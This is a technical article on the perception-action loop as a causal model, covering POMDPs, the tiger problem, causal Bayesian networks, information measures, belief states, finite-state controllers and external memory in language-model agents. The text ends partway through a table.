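# The perception-action loop as a causal model: agents, memory and partially observable environments

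## Partial observability, causal graphs and measures of information

The perception-action loop, or sensorimotor loop, is the repeating cycle in which an agent senses its surroundings, updates its memory, acts, and by acting changes what it will sense next. The agent may be an animal, a robot or a piece of software. In most cases of interest, it senses only part of its world. A cleaning robot's bumper, for example, registers contact with something but not the layout of the room. Four variables describe one turn of the cycle: the world state W, the sensor value S, the memory state M and the action A. With one copy of each variable per time step, the loop becomes a network of causes and effects running forward in time. This network can be used to study what the agent's memory has to retain, what its actions bring about, and how much information passes from the world into the agent and back.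 The theory comes from fields that developed separately: operations research for decisions under uncertainty, statistics and computer science for causal graphs, and communications engineering for measuring information.

### Acting without seeing the state

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step in a world where outcomes are partly random. It has a finite set of world states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities P(w′ | w, a) for the next state w′ after action a in state w, and a reward R(w, a), the expected payoff of that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in.

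In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent does not observe the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, add two components to the Markov decision process: a finite set of sensor values, and the probabilities P(s′ | w′, a) of reading s′ after action a has led to state w′. (They write s for the state and o for the observation.) Letting the reading also depend on the earlier state would add no expressive power, since any such model can be converted into the standard form by using a larger set of states. The agent's task is to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

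The model has no separate category of actions for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, every action both changes the world and informs the agent. For example, stopping to ask the way delays a robot, and it learns that it was in a dead end by driving into a wall. They also assume that the tables are complete and correct, so the agent is uncertain about the state of the world but not about how the world works.

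The tiger problem is a small example that shows most of the effects of partial observability. An agent stands before two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can open either door or listen, which carries a small penalty and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time.

| Action | Payoff if the tiger is on the left | Payoff if the tiger is on the right | Tiger afterwards | Sensor reading afterwards |
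|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Stays where it was | Correct side with probability 0.85 |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Left or right, 0.5 each | "Left" or "right", 0.5 each |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Left or right, 0.5 each | "Left" or "right", 0.5 each |

Opening a door resets the problem, and the observation that follows has an equal chance of indicating left or right, regardless of the tiger's new position. Choosing a door at random yields (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average, so an agent with no information and one move left does better to listen, for a reward of −1. With more moves left, how well it can do depends on what it remembers from one observation to the next, ideally the probability that the tiger is on each side (its belief state).

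### Graphs and what they imply about dependence

Kaelbling and colleagues concede a weakness in their methods, which have to list every state of the world separately and cannot build it up from parts as a Bayesian network does. A Bayesian network consists of a directed graph without cycles, with one node for each variable, and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution of all the variables is the product of the tables:

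P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. Let W be the position of the tiger and S₁ and S₂ two successive hearings. Arrows run from W to each hearing, and the product is P(w) P(s₁ | w) P(s₂ | w). The probability that the tiger is on the left and the agent hears it there twice is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.36. With ten hearings, a full table of the joint distribution would need 2,047 independent numbers, while the network needs 21. The saving comes from the missing arrows. That no arrow joins S₁ to S₂ is an assumption, namely that a mistake in one hearing makes a mistake in the next no more likely; if an echo in the hall distorted both, the graph would need another node.

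We can answer many questions about dependence from the graph alone, without specifying any probabilities. The answers depend on how the arrows meet along a path between two variables, where a path may run with or against the arrows.

In a chain, one arrow follows another. Suppose an agent always opens the door opposite the last sound, so that W → S → A. Its choice of door depends on where the tiger is. But once an observer knows what the agent heard, also knowing the tiger's position doesn't help predict the choice, and the chain is blocked at S.

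A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in S₁ ← W → S₂. If the first hearing is "left", the second is also "left" with probability 0.745 rather than 0.5, although neither hearing affects the other. Given the tiger's position, the two hearings are independent, and the second is correct with probability 0.85 whatever the first one was.

The pattern reverses for a collider, which is a common effect of two variables. Suppose the agent chooses its door by tossing a coin, and let R be the payoff, so that W → R ← A. The door and the tiger's location are independent, but once an observer learns that the payoff was −100, the choice of door reveals where the tiger was. Learning of any later consequence of the payoff, such as a bandage on the agent's arm, has a similar but weaker effect. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) illustrates this phenomenon, known as Berkson's paradox, with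 two independent coin tosses. Learning that at least one landed tails makes them dependent, because if the first is heads, the second must be tails.

The rule for paths of any length combines these cases. A set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them (the d stands for "directional"). A 1988 theorem of Verma and Pearl states that Z d-separates X and Y if and only if X and Y are independent given Z for every possible choice of tables on that graph. *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) starts from this theorem. Variables that Z does not d-separate can still be independent given Z, because particular tables may cancel the effect of an arrow. In the tiger problem, for example, the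 general graph has an arrow from the world state to the sensor, yet just after a door opens the reading is a fair coin toss for either position of the tiger.

### What makes a network causal

So far, nothing requires the arrows to stand for causes. The joint distribution of the tiger's position w and a single hearing s can be factored as P(w) P(s | w) or as P(s) P(w | s), and because the two positions are equally likely, both factorizations use the same numbers, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.15. A graph with its arrow from the sound to the tiger therefore fits any record of tigers and hearings as well as one with its arrow from the tiger to the sound.

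The difference appears when somebody interferes. Suppose a hidden loudspeaker makes the agent hear a growl on the left whatever the tiger is doing. Pearl writes do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x from outside, and the intervention deletes the factor of X from the product:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over all Vᵢ other than X, with X = x in the remaining tables

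This is the truncated factorisation, or truncated product. Values of X other than x get probability zero. If the arrow runs from tiger to sound, deleting P(s | w) leaves P(w), so the tiger is still on the left with probability 0.5. If the arrow ran the other way, deleting P(s) would leave P(w | s), so playing a recording on the left would raise the probability of a tiger there to 0.85. Only the first graph gives the right answer. A Bayesian network is causal when the truncated product is correct for every intervention, which requires each table to describe a mechanism that does not change when someone intervenes on another.

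That requirement goes beyond the joint distribution. Pearl's general rule is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test, and *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) starts from the same premise. The assumption is harmless in a designed problem like the tiger problem, because the designer decides what causes what, but researchers have to justify it when they study an animal or a trained network.

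A structural causal model is more detailed than a causal Bayesian network. Each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term,

X = f(causes of X, noise),

and a probability distribution over the noise terms supplies all the chance in the model. A hearing of the tiger, for example, could be the function "S = W if N = 0, and the opposite side if N = 1", where the noise N equals 1 with probability 0.15. An intervention replaces the function for one variable by a constant and leaves the other functions alone. When the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent of one another, the model yields the product formula and the truncated product as consequences. Any POMDP, together with a rule for choosing actions, fits this form. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, write the next world state as a function of the present state, the action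 and an independent noise term, and treat a change in the agent's way of choosing actions as an intervention on the function that produces them.

Such a model lets one ask questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use an invented disease to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance, which usually comes with high blood pressure, and doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Treated patients survive in 74% of cases and untreated ones in 32%, which is a fact about association. If everyone had to take the drug, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it. The drug harms most people, but treated patients survive more often because resistance is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and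 survival. A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in cases whose outcome is already known, such as how many of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. In this model the answer is about 2%, which no experiment could measure directly because patients who have already died cannot be treated. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, answers about association do not determine answers about interventions, and answers about interventions do not determine answers about counterfactuals.

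### Measuring information in bits

D-separation gives a yes or no answer about dependence. For a matter of degree one needs the quantities of information theory, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, developed for telegraph and telephone lines. The entropy of a variable measures the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −∑ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable with only one possible value has an entropy of 0. H(p) usually denotes the entropy of a variable whose two values have probabilities p and 1 − p, so H(0.5) = 1. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known.

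Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of the other brings:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Before it listens, the agent in the tiger problem has 1 bit of uncertainty about the tiger. After one hearing, the tiger is on the side of the sound with probability 0.85, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(0.15) = 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) + 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) ≈ 0.41 + 0.20 = 0.61 bits.

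A single hearing therefore carries 1 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits about the tiger. An error-free hearing would carry 1 bit, so the 15% error rate removes well over half of the information. The reading after opening a door carries 1 − H(0.5) = 0 bits.

Mutual information is symmetric, I(X; Y) = I(Y; X), so it cannot distinguish a cause from its effect. A positive value also does not show that either variable influences the other. The two hearings S₁ and S₂ share about 0.18 bits, but only because both depend on the tiger. Ay and Polani remark that people often mistake such dependence for a causal relationship in applications.

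Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for someone who already knows Z, averaged over the values of Z. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, so it can measure the dependence in each of the three patterns of arrows. In the fork, conditioning on W reduces the mutual information between S₁ and S₂ from 0.18 bits to 0. In the collider, conditioning on R increases the mutual information between W and A. If the door is chosen by coin toss, I(W; A) = 0 but I(W; A | R) = 1 bit, because the payoff and the door together reveal the tiger. Conditional mutual information also measures how much an agent that remembers the first hearing learns from a second. This is I(W; S₂ | S₁) ≈ 0.21 bits, less than the 0.39 bits from the first hearing because the agent already knows part of what the second conveys. Both hearings together provide 0.60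 bits.

The information that gets through a noisy device depends on what goes in as well as on the device. If the tiger were on the left nine times out of ten, a hearing would carry only about 0.15 bits, simply because there would be less left to learn. To describe the device on its own, one takes the best case. The capacity of a channel with input X and output Y is

C = max I(X; Y), over all probability distributions of the input X.

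MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces the binary symmetric channel with the example of a disk drive that flips each bit with probability f. The channel's capacity is 1 − H(f), reached when zeros and ones are equally likely as inputs. Hearing the tiger once is an example of this channel with f = 0.15, and since the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the 0.39 bits are also the capacity. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh describe a faulty typewriter with 27 keys, each of which prints its own character or one of its two neighbours, with probability one third each. The capacity is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits per keystroke. One way to reach this is to use only every third key, which leaves nine characters that can never be confused.

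None of these quantities depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would have reason to listen more often before opening a door, but each observation would still have a capacity of 0.39 bits.

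## Why an agent that cannot see the state needs memory

After a single growl in the tiger problem, opening the door away from the sound has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening again gives −1. A reactive agent's action depends only on its current sensor value, so it chooses its action after ten growls in a row from the left just as it would after one. Its best policy is therefore to listen forever, for a reward of −1 per step.

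An agent with the same sensor can do better if it remembers what it heard last time. If it heard the tiger on the left both times, the tiger is there with probability 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.970, and opening the right door is worth 6.68. From the 1960s onwards, control theorists and operations researchers worked out one general answer to what an agent must remember from one step to the next, which is a probability for each state of the world.

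### Updating a belief

The belief state b assigns to each world state w its probability, given everything the agent has sensed and done so far. Suppose the agent takes action a and then reads s′. It begins by predicting where the action has taken the world:

P(w′ | b, a) = ∑ P(w′ | w, a) b(w), summed over all w

It then weights each state by P(s′ | w′, a), the probability that this state would produce the reading. The weighted values generally add up to less than 1, so the agent divides them by their sum, P(s′ | b, a), which is the probability that the reading had before it arrived. In one line,

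b′(w′) = P(s′ | w′, a) ∑ P(w′ | w, a) b(w) / P(s′ | b, a)

The prediction relies on the Markov assumption and requires that the agent chose action *a* using only its own past readings and actions. If the choice were made by someone who could see the state, it would be evidence about the state. The weighting is Bayes' rule.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. When a robot tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves west, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. The robot starts in one of the three plain cells, each equally likely, tries to move east, and does not see the goal.

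| Cell | Belief at the start | After the prediction | After the reading "no goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

Cell 2, for instance, receives 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 from successful moves out of cell 1. The reading rules out the goal, and dividing the other entries by their sum of 0.667 gives the last column. Seeing one more plain cell has therefore given the robot information about where it is. If it tries east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736, and the robot has good reason to turn round.

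In the tiger problem, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged when the agent listens, because listening does not move the tiger. Hearing the tiger on one side then multiplies the odds that it is there by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5.

### Why the belief is enough

A belief about two doors is a single number, whereas the history behind it may contain thousands of readings. An agent that keeps the number and discards the history loses nothing, and the argument for this runs backwards from the last move. With one move left, the expected reward of action a is ∑ b(w) R(w, a), so two agents with different histories but the same belief have the same best action and can expect the same reward. Suppose this also holds with t − 1 moves left. With t moves left, the probability of each possible reading depends only on b and a, and so does the new belief b′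 to which that reading would lead. The most an agent can expect to earn is then again a function of its belief:

Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ ∑ b(w) R(w, a) + γ ∑ P(s′ | b, a) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

where the second sum runs over the possible readings s′. By induction, the rest of the history is useless at every horizon. Statisticians call a summary of this kind a sufficient statistic. Kaelbling and colleagues credit the result to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, and to Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. It turns a POMDP into an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are beliefs, and the agent always knows its own belief.

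The agent needs to remember more than the most probable state. That state is the same whether the agent has heard a sound from the left once or twice, but the agent should open a door only after hearing it twice.

The proof also assumes that the agent's tables are correct. Kaelbling and colleagues note that in the converted problem the agent seems to earn reward just for believing it is in a good state. This is harmless as long as the belief matches the true frequencies. But an agent that believed its hearing was 95% reliable would, with one move left, open a door after a single growl. It would expect to gain 4.5 but would lose 6.5 on average.

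Even with two world states there are infinitely many beliefs, so a table cannot list Vₜ for each one. Smallwood and Sondik instead described Vₜ using a finite set of plans. A plan for t moves is a tree, with an action at the root and, for each possible reading, a branch to the next action. If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, the one-move plan "open the right door" is worth 10b − 100(1 − b), which is a straight line in b. The value of every longer plan is also linear in b, because it is the average of the plan's values in each world state, weighted by the belief. Vₜ is the highest of these lines at each point, so it consists of straight pieces and bends upwards. With one move left in the tiger problem there are three pieces, which meet at b = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and between these points the agent should listen.

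With two moves left there are 27 plans, and only five are best for some belief. All five begin with listening, since an agent that opened a door first would know nothing about the tiger's new position and would do best to listen on its last move. With four moves left there are more than 14 million plans, so the algorithms of the period concentrate on discarding plans that are not best for any belief. These algorithms compute V₁, V₂ and so on in turn, a procedure known as value iteration. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues report that their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 sensor values.

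### Finite-state controllers

The agent in the tiger problem does not have to calculate probabilities at all. Let d be the number of hearings from the left minus the number from the right since a door last opened. Each hearing from the left multiplies the odds of a tiger on the left by 0.85/0.15 and each hearing from the right divides them by the same factor, so the order of the hearings makes no difference, and

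b = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)ᵈ)

For d = 0, 1 and 2 this gives 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970. The count determines the belief, so an agent that remembers only the count has all the information it can use.

Suppose the agent opens a door as soon as the count reaches 2 or −2. Two hearings in a row agree with probability 0.745. If they agree, the agent opens a door, and otherwise the count returns to 0. The agent needs 1/0.745 pairs of hearings on average, or 2.68 hearings. Opening a door yields an average reward of 6.68, from which 2.68 is deducted for listening, leaving about 4.0 per round. A round takes 3.68 steps, so the average reward is 1.08 per step. Opening after one hearing would lose 3.75 per step, and waiting until the count reaches 3 or −3 would yield 0.98. No rule yields more than 1.08 per step in the long run, even one that uses the complete history.

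Kaelbling and colleagues obtained the same rule by computation, with rewards discounted over time. The optimal plan had the same structure for every number of remaining moves from 56 to 105, where they reached the limit of their numerical precision. They could then fold the plan into a graph with loops, which they call a plan graph. It is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of nodes. Each node has an action and, for each possible reading, an arrow to the next node. The tiger controller has five nodes. The action is to listen at three of them, for counts of −1, 0 and 1, and to open a door at the other two.

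An agent's performance depends on the arrows between its nodes as well as on the number of nodes. Suppose another five-node agent remembers its latest hearing instead of the count, and opens a door when two successive hearings agree. After hearing left, right, right, it opens the left door, although the count is only −1 and the probability that the tiger is on the right is 0.85. This agent earns about 0.67 a step.

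An agent that hears less reliably needs more memory. If each hearing is correct only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger five more times on one side than on the other, which takes about 15 hearings on average. They know of no general limit on the size of the best controller for a problem of a given size. For some problems with only two world states, no finite controller is optimal, because the agent would have to count without limit. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, Sondik (1978) identified a class of policies, called finitely transient, whose value functions are piecewise linear even over an unlimited future. The tiger problem has an optimal policy of this kind.

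Later work took the controller itself as the thing to improve. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, starts from some controller and repeatedly replaces it by a better one. To compare controllers one needs the value of being at node n while the world is in state w:

V(n, w) = R(w, aₙ) + γ ∑ P(w′ | w, aₙ) P(s′ | w′, aₙ) V(n′, w′)

Here aₙ is the action at node n, n′ is the node the controller moves to after reading s′, and the sum runs over all w′ and s′. For the tiger controller, this is a system of ten linear equations. Hansen reports that an algorithm built this way can outperform value iteration on problems with an unlimited horizon.

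Others fixed the size of the controller in advance. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) looks for the best controller with a given number of nodes. That problem is also intractable in general, but it is much easier when the POMDP or the controller has a restricted form. *Bounded Finite State Controllers* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2003) searches among controllers of bounded size that can choose actions with some randomness.

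| Memory | What it holds | How large it gets | Best average in the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every action and reading | Grows at each step | 1.08 a step |
| Belief state | A probability for each world state | Fixed set of real numbers | 1.08 a step |
| Finite-state controller | The current node | Fixed, here five nodes | 1.08 a step |
| None | Only the current reading is available | Nothing to store | −1 a step |

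The belief works for every POMDP, but the agent needs a model of the world to compute it. Once built, a controller can run without a model, but it may perform worse if it has too few nodes.

### Acting without memory

In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) studied agents with no memory because estimating the hidden state has practical drawbacks. Estimation methods usually assume that the designer knows how many states there are. They also need a great deal of data and computation, and whatever the agent learns about control before the estimate is accurate is wasted.

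An agent without memory can often do better by acting at random. The robot in the corridor gets the same reading in all three plain cells. If it always tries to go east, it takes about 4.5 moves on average to reach the goal, mainly because it gets stuck against the wall when it starts in cell 4. If it tries east with probability 3/4 and west otherwise, it takes about 2.9 moves. The robot cannot tell the cells apart, but varying its action means it sometimes moves the right way in each.

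Singh and colleagues use an example to show that the gain can be arbitrarily large. The world has two states that produce the same reading. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the world to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The rewarded action differs between the two states. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that sees the state can get a total discounted reward of 10. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action gets at best 1 on the first step and −1 on every later step, for a discounted total of −8. If it instead chose by a fair coin toss at each step, its expected total would be 0. All these totals are proportional to R.

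Randomising recovers only part of the loss. An agent that alternates between the actions collects at least 8, because it can go wrong only on the first step. It needs no sensor input, only one bit of memory to store its last action. A given action always leaves the world in the same state, wherever it started, so the last action identifies the current state. In the tiger problem randomising does not help, because a reactive agent loses at least 6.5 on average whenever it opens a door.

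Hidden states also cause errors in standard learning methods. One of the simplest, TD(0), estimates the value of a reading as the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next reading. Singh and colleagues describe a case in which two readings both lead, without reward, to the same third reading. Two world states lie behind that third reading, so one of the first two readings is always followed by a reward of 2 a step later and the other is not. TD(0) gives those two readings the same value. A Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every state at once, but a memoryless agent that cannot see the state may have to accept less future reward after one reading to get more after another. Williams and Singh (1998) avoid this conflict by maximising the average reward per step, and present an algorithm that learns random memoryless policies to do so.

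Finding the best deterministic rule from readings to actions is also hard. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling cite Littman's proof that finding an optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They add that such policies still perform fairly well in many partially observable problems.

### Memory that need not be a belief

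The four kinds of memory in the table share one form. An agent has a rule for choosing an action from its memory and a rule for updating the memory:

A = π(M) and M′ = U(M, A, S′)

For an agent that keeps its full history, the update rule U appends the latest action and reading to the memory M. U can also be the belief update, the transitions of a controller, or a rule that overwrites M with the latest reading. Recent work calls M an agent state and the pair (π, U) an agent-state policy. M does not have to consist of probabilities or represent the world in a recognisable way, so the hidden activations of a recurrent neural network can serve as M even if a researcher could not read a belief from them.

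*Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (Wilson, December 2025) connects these policies with process functions, a construction from the foundations of physics. A process function describes a procedure with a gap that any function of the right type can fill. Here the environment fills the gap, taking an action and returning a reading. The process function w takes the old memory and the reading and gives the new memory and the action. The action depends on the reading and the reading on the action, which looks circular. The definition therefore requires that, for every old memory and every function from actions to readings, exactly one reading leads to an action that the environment turns back into that reading.

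That requirement determines the order of events. Suppose that, for some memory, the agent would do a₁ if it read s₁ and a₂ if it read s₂. An environment that returns s₁ after a₁ and s₂ after a₂ would then have two consistent outcomes, which the definition forbids. The action therefore cannot depend on what the agent reads in the same round, so the agent must act from memory and read the result afterwards. Wilson proves that agent-state policies correspond one to one to these functions, if policies that behave alike in every environment count as the same. The theorem covers only deterministic agents and environments. It does not identify good memories, but it derives the timing of the loop, which the definition of an agent-state policy assumes.

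With several agents, the same kind of condition no longer fixes an order. In one example with three parties, each party's action depends on the other two parties' readings in the same round, yet exactly one outcome is consistent however the environment responds. Wilson constructs a decision problem in which teams with such circular dependence outperform any team with a definite order. This is a mathematical curiosity for agents whose causes run forward in time, since physicists use the functions that describe such dependence to model time loops without paradoxes.

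### External memory in language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the actions, such as searching the web or calling another program. On long tasks, these agents often rely on an external memory, a store of notes that they write and later retrieve. Two papers from 2026 describe such a store in terms of POMDPs, but one treats it as part of the agent and the other as part of the environment.

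Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, treat the memory store as an approximate belief state. They object that most existing systems save each observation as one definite conclusion. If a service fails to respond several times, the agent records that the service is broken and stops using it, so it never makes the observation that would correct the record. Their system, BeliefMem, saves several candidate conclusions (the service is broken, the service is temporarily limiting requests), each with a probability p. An observation that supports a candidate with strength Δ changes p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), capped at 0.99. For example, if p = 0.6 and Δ = 0.5, p becomes 0.8. They report that BeliefMem had the best average results among the memory systems they compared, both on long conversations and on simulated household tasks.

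The stored values are not strictly a belief state, as Liao and colleagues point out. They need not add up to 1, because new candidates may appear at any time. They can also fall more sharply after contrary evidence. An observation that supports a rival conclusion reduces a candidate's probability to 0.25, whereas in the tiger problem, hearing the tiger once from the right after five times from the left would only lower the exact belief from 0.9998 to 0.9990. The abrupt drop makes more sense for a service that may fail or recover at any moment. An exact update would account for such changes in its prediction step, but BeliefMem has no model of how the world changes.

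An agent can also store its memory outside itself. Peshkin and colleagues gave a learning agent a few bits of external memory, which it could set and clear by its actions and read along with its sensor. The agent stays reactive. In one of their problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot see whether it is full. It sets a bit when it unloads, clears it when it loads, and uses the bit to choose its direction. With enough bits, the best reactive policy for the problem with added memory is optimal for the original problem. The tiger agent could likewise store its count in the environment, for example as chalk marks on a wall.

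*AtomMem* (Huo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The world state consists of the external environment and the contents of the memory, which starts empty for each task. The agent's actions include creating, reading, updating and deleting notes. It sees one note, a scratchpad, at every step, and sees other notes only after requesting them. The model is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task, and has to learn from that what is worth writing down.

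Huo and colleagues tested the system on questions about large collections of documents and on web searches. Training raised its average score from 50.3 to 58.8. MemAgent, a trained system that rewrites a summary at every step, averaged 56.7, though it scored slightly higher on one of the two web benchmarks (50.0 against 48.7). The comparison with the untrained version is more informative, because both versions had the same four operations and differed only in whether the model had learned when to use them.

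An agent still needs a belief when its memory is in the world. Peshkin's cart always sees its bit, but an AtomMem agent sees only part of its store, so the notes it wrote earlier are a hidden state. By Åström's result, an ideal agent in this position would need probabilities for the contents of its notes as well as for the rest of the world.

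## The loop drawn as a causal Bayesian network

The tables of a POMDP give the probability of the next world state for each action, but no probability for the action itself, which is an input from outside. That is enough for planning, where one compares actions the agent might take. Measuring how much the agent's memory reveals about the world, or how strongly its actions depend on what it senses, also requires a rule for choosing actions. From 2000 onwards, several researchers therefore gave the agent its own nodes and tables in the same network as the world. *Models of information processing in the sensorimotor loop* (Polani and Moller, 2009) uses a causal Bayesian network for this purpose, with the agent's actions as part of the model.

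### Control with and without a sensor

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, applied the idea to a single act of control. The world starts in state W, a controller takes some state C, and the two together determine the next world state W′. (They write X for the world state.) C stands for the sensor and the actuator combined. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a lawn sprinkler on a timer, while a closed-loop controller responds to the state of the world. In their longer paper of 2004, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd draw the two kinds of control as graphs that differ by one arrow, from W to C. The joint distributions differ by one factor:

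Open loop: P(w) P(c) P(w′ | w, c)

Closed loop: P(w) P(c | w) P(w′ | w, c)

They measure the effect of control by the drop in entropy, ΔH = H(W) − H(W′). This doesn't measure whether the controller reaches its goal. A controller that always sets a switch to "on" when the goal is "off" removes all uncertainty but fails every time. However, a controller that cannot reduce entropy cannot hold a system near any target, so they treat entropy reduction as a prerequisite for control.

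Some reductions need no information. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, because many starting states lead to the same final state. The bound on closed-loop control therefore has one term for what a controller can achieve blindly and one for what it learns:

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(W; C)

Here ΔH(open) is the largest reduction in entropy that any open-loop controller can achieve. Each bit the controller gathers about the world can remove at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

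Suppose that the world is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the controller can only keep it or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the bit's entropy, because the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not it is flipped. With a perfect sensor, the case that Touchette and Lloyd work out, the controller flips the bit whenever the sensor reads 1, so the bit always ends at 0. If the sensor is right only 85% of the time, the bit ends at 0 when the reading is correct and at 1 when it is wrong. The remaining entropy is then H(0.15) ≈ 0.61 bits, so the controller has removed 0.39 bits. The information the reading carries about the world, I(W; C), is also 0.39 bits, the same as for a hearing in the tiger problem. Since ΔH(open) is 0, the controller removes exactly as much entropy as the bound allows.

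The same example shows why it matters that the controller is part of the network. Someone who only watches the closed loop will find that the bit is 0 after 85% of flips. But if they forced the controller to flip the bit regardless of the sensor reading, the bit would be 0 after only half of the flips.

The bound follows from an observation in the 2004 paper, that a closed-loop controller is essentially an open-loop controller that starts from P(w | c) instead of P(w). The average entropy of that starting point is H(W | C) = H(W) − I(W; C). From there, a fixed action can remove at most ΔH(open). An observer who doesn't know c is at least as uncertain about the outcome, on average, as one who does, so

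H(W′) ≥ H(W′ | C) ≥ H(W) − I(W; C) − ΔH(open),

and rearranging the terms gives the bound.

For this argument to work, ΔH(open) has to be the largest reduction over all starting distributions, not just the reduction for the actual one. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in any of four cells, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One command moves it to cell 1 from cell 2 and leaves it in place in cells 1, 3 and 4. The other moves it to cell 1 from cells 3 and 4, from cell 1 to 3, and from cell 2 to 4. Without a sensor, either command leaves the robot in cell 1 with probability 1/2 and in cells 3 and 4 with probability 1/4 each. The remaining uncertainty is 1.5 bits, a reduction of 0.5. A sensor that shows whether the robot is in cells 1–2 or cells 3–4 provides 1 bit, and the controller can then always bring the robot to cell 1. This removes 2 bits, more than 0.5 + 1. The bound still holds,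 because an open-loop controller could have removed a full bit if the robot had been equally likely to start in cell 1 or 2.

Touchette and Lloyd show that an open-loop controller gains nothing by choosing its action at random, because mixing the outcomes of several actions cannot lower the entropy below that of the best single action. A reactive agent that seeks reward can gain from choosing at random, as the robot in the corridor did.

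ΔH(open) can also be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow by a factor of 2^λ per step on average, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent in bits. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), with a controller that keeps x near a target by making small changes to r. If every available setting of r is chaotic and the smallest exponent among them is λ, uncertainty about x grows by at least λ bits per step under open-loop control. The sensor must supply at least that many bits per step to keep the uncertainty constant. With λ = 1, for example, the interval in which x might lie doubles in width at each step, and the controller needs the sensor to identify which half x is in.

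The bound covers one act of control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for the physical entropy of a system under repeated control.

### Unrolling the loop in time

An agent that acts repeatedly can carry information from one act to the next, so its memory needs a node as well. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used such a network in 2004 to follow information through an agent's environment. Ay and Zahedi (2014), in *On the Causal Structure of the Sensorimotor Loop*, give its general form. (They write C for the memory state.)

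To draw the loop as a Bayesian network, which may not contain cycles, we give each variable a separate node at each time step. An action affects the next state of the world, not the state the agent sensed, so the arrow from the action Aₜ leads to Wₜ₊₁ rather than back to Wₜ. All arrows then run either forward in time or, within a step, in the order world, sensor, memory, action, and no path along them returns to its starting point.

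The same four mechanisms operate at every step.

| Mechanism | Variable it sets | Direct causes | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, α | Wₜ | Wₜ₋₁ and Aₜ₋₁ | The tiger stays put while the agent listens |
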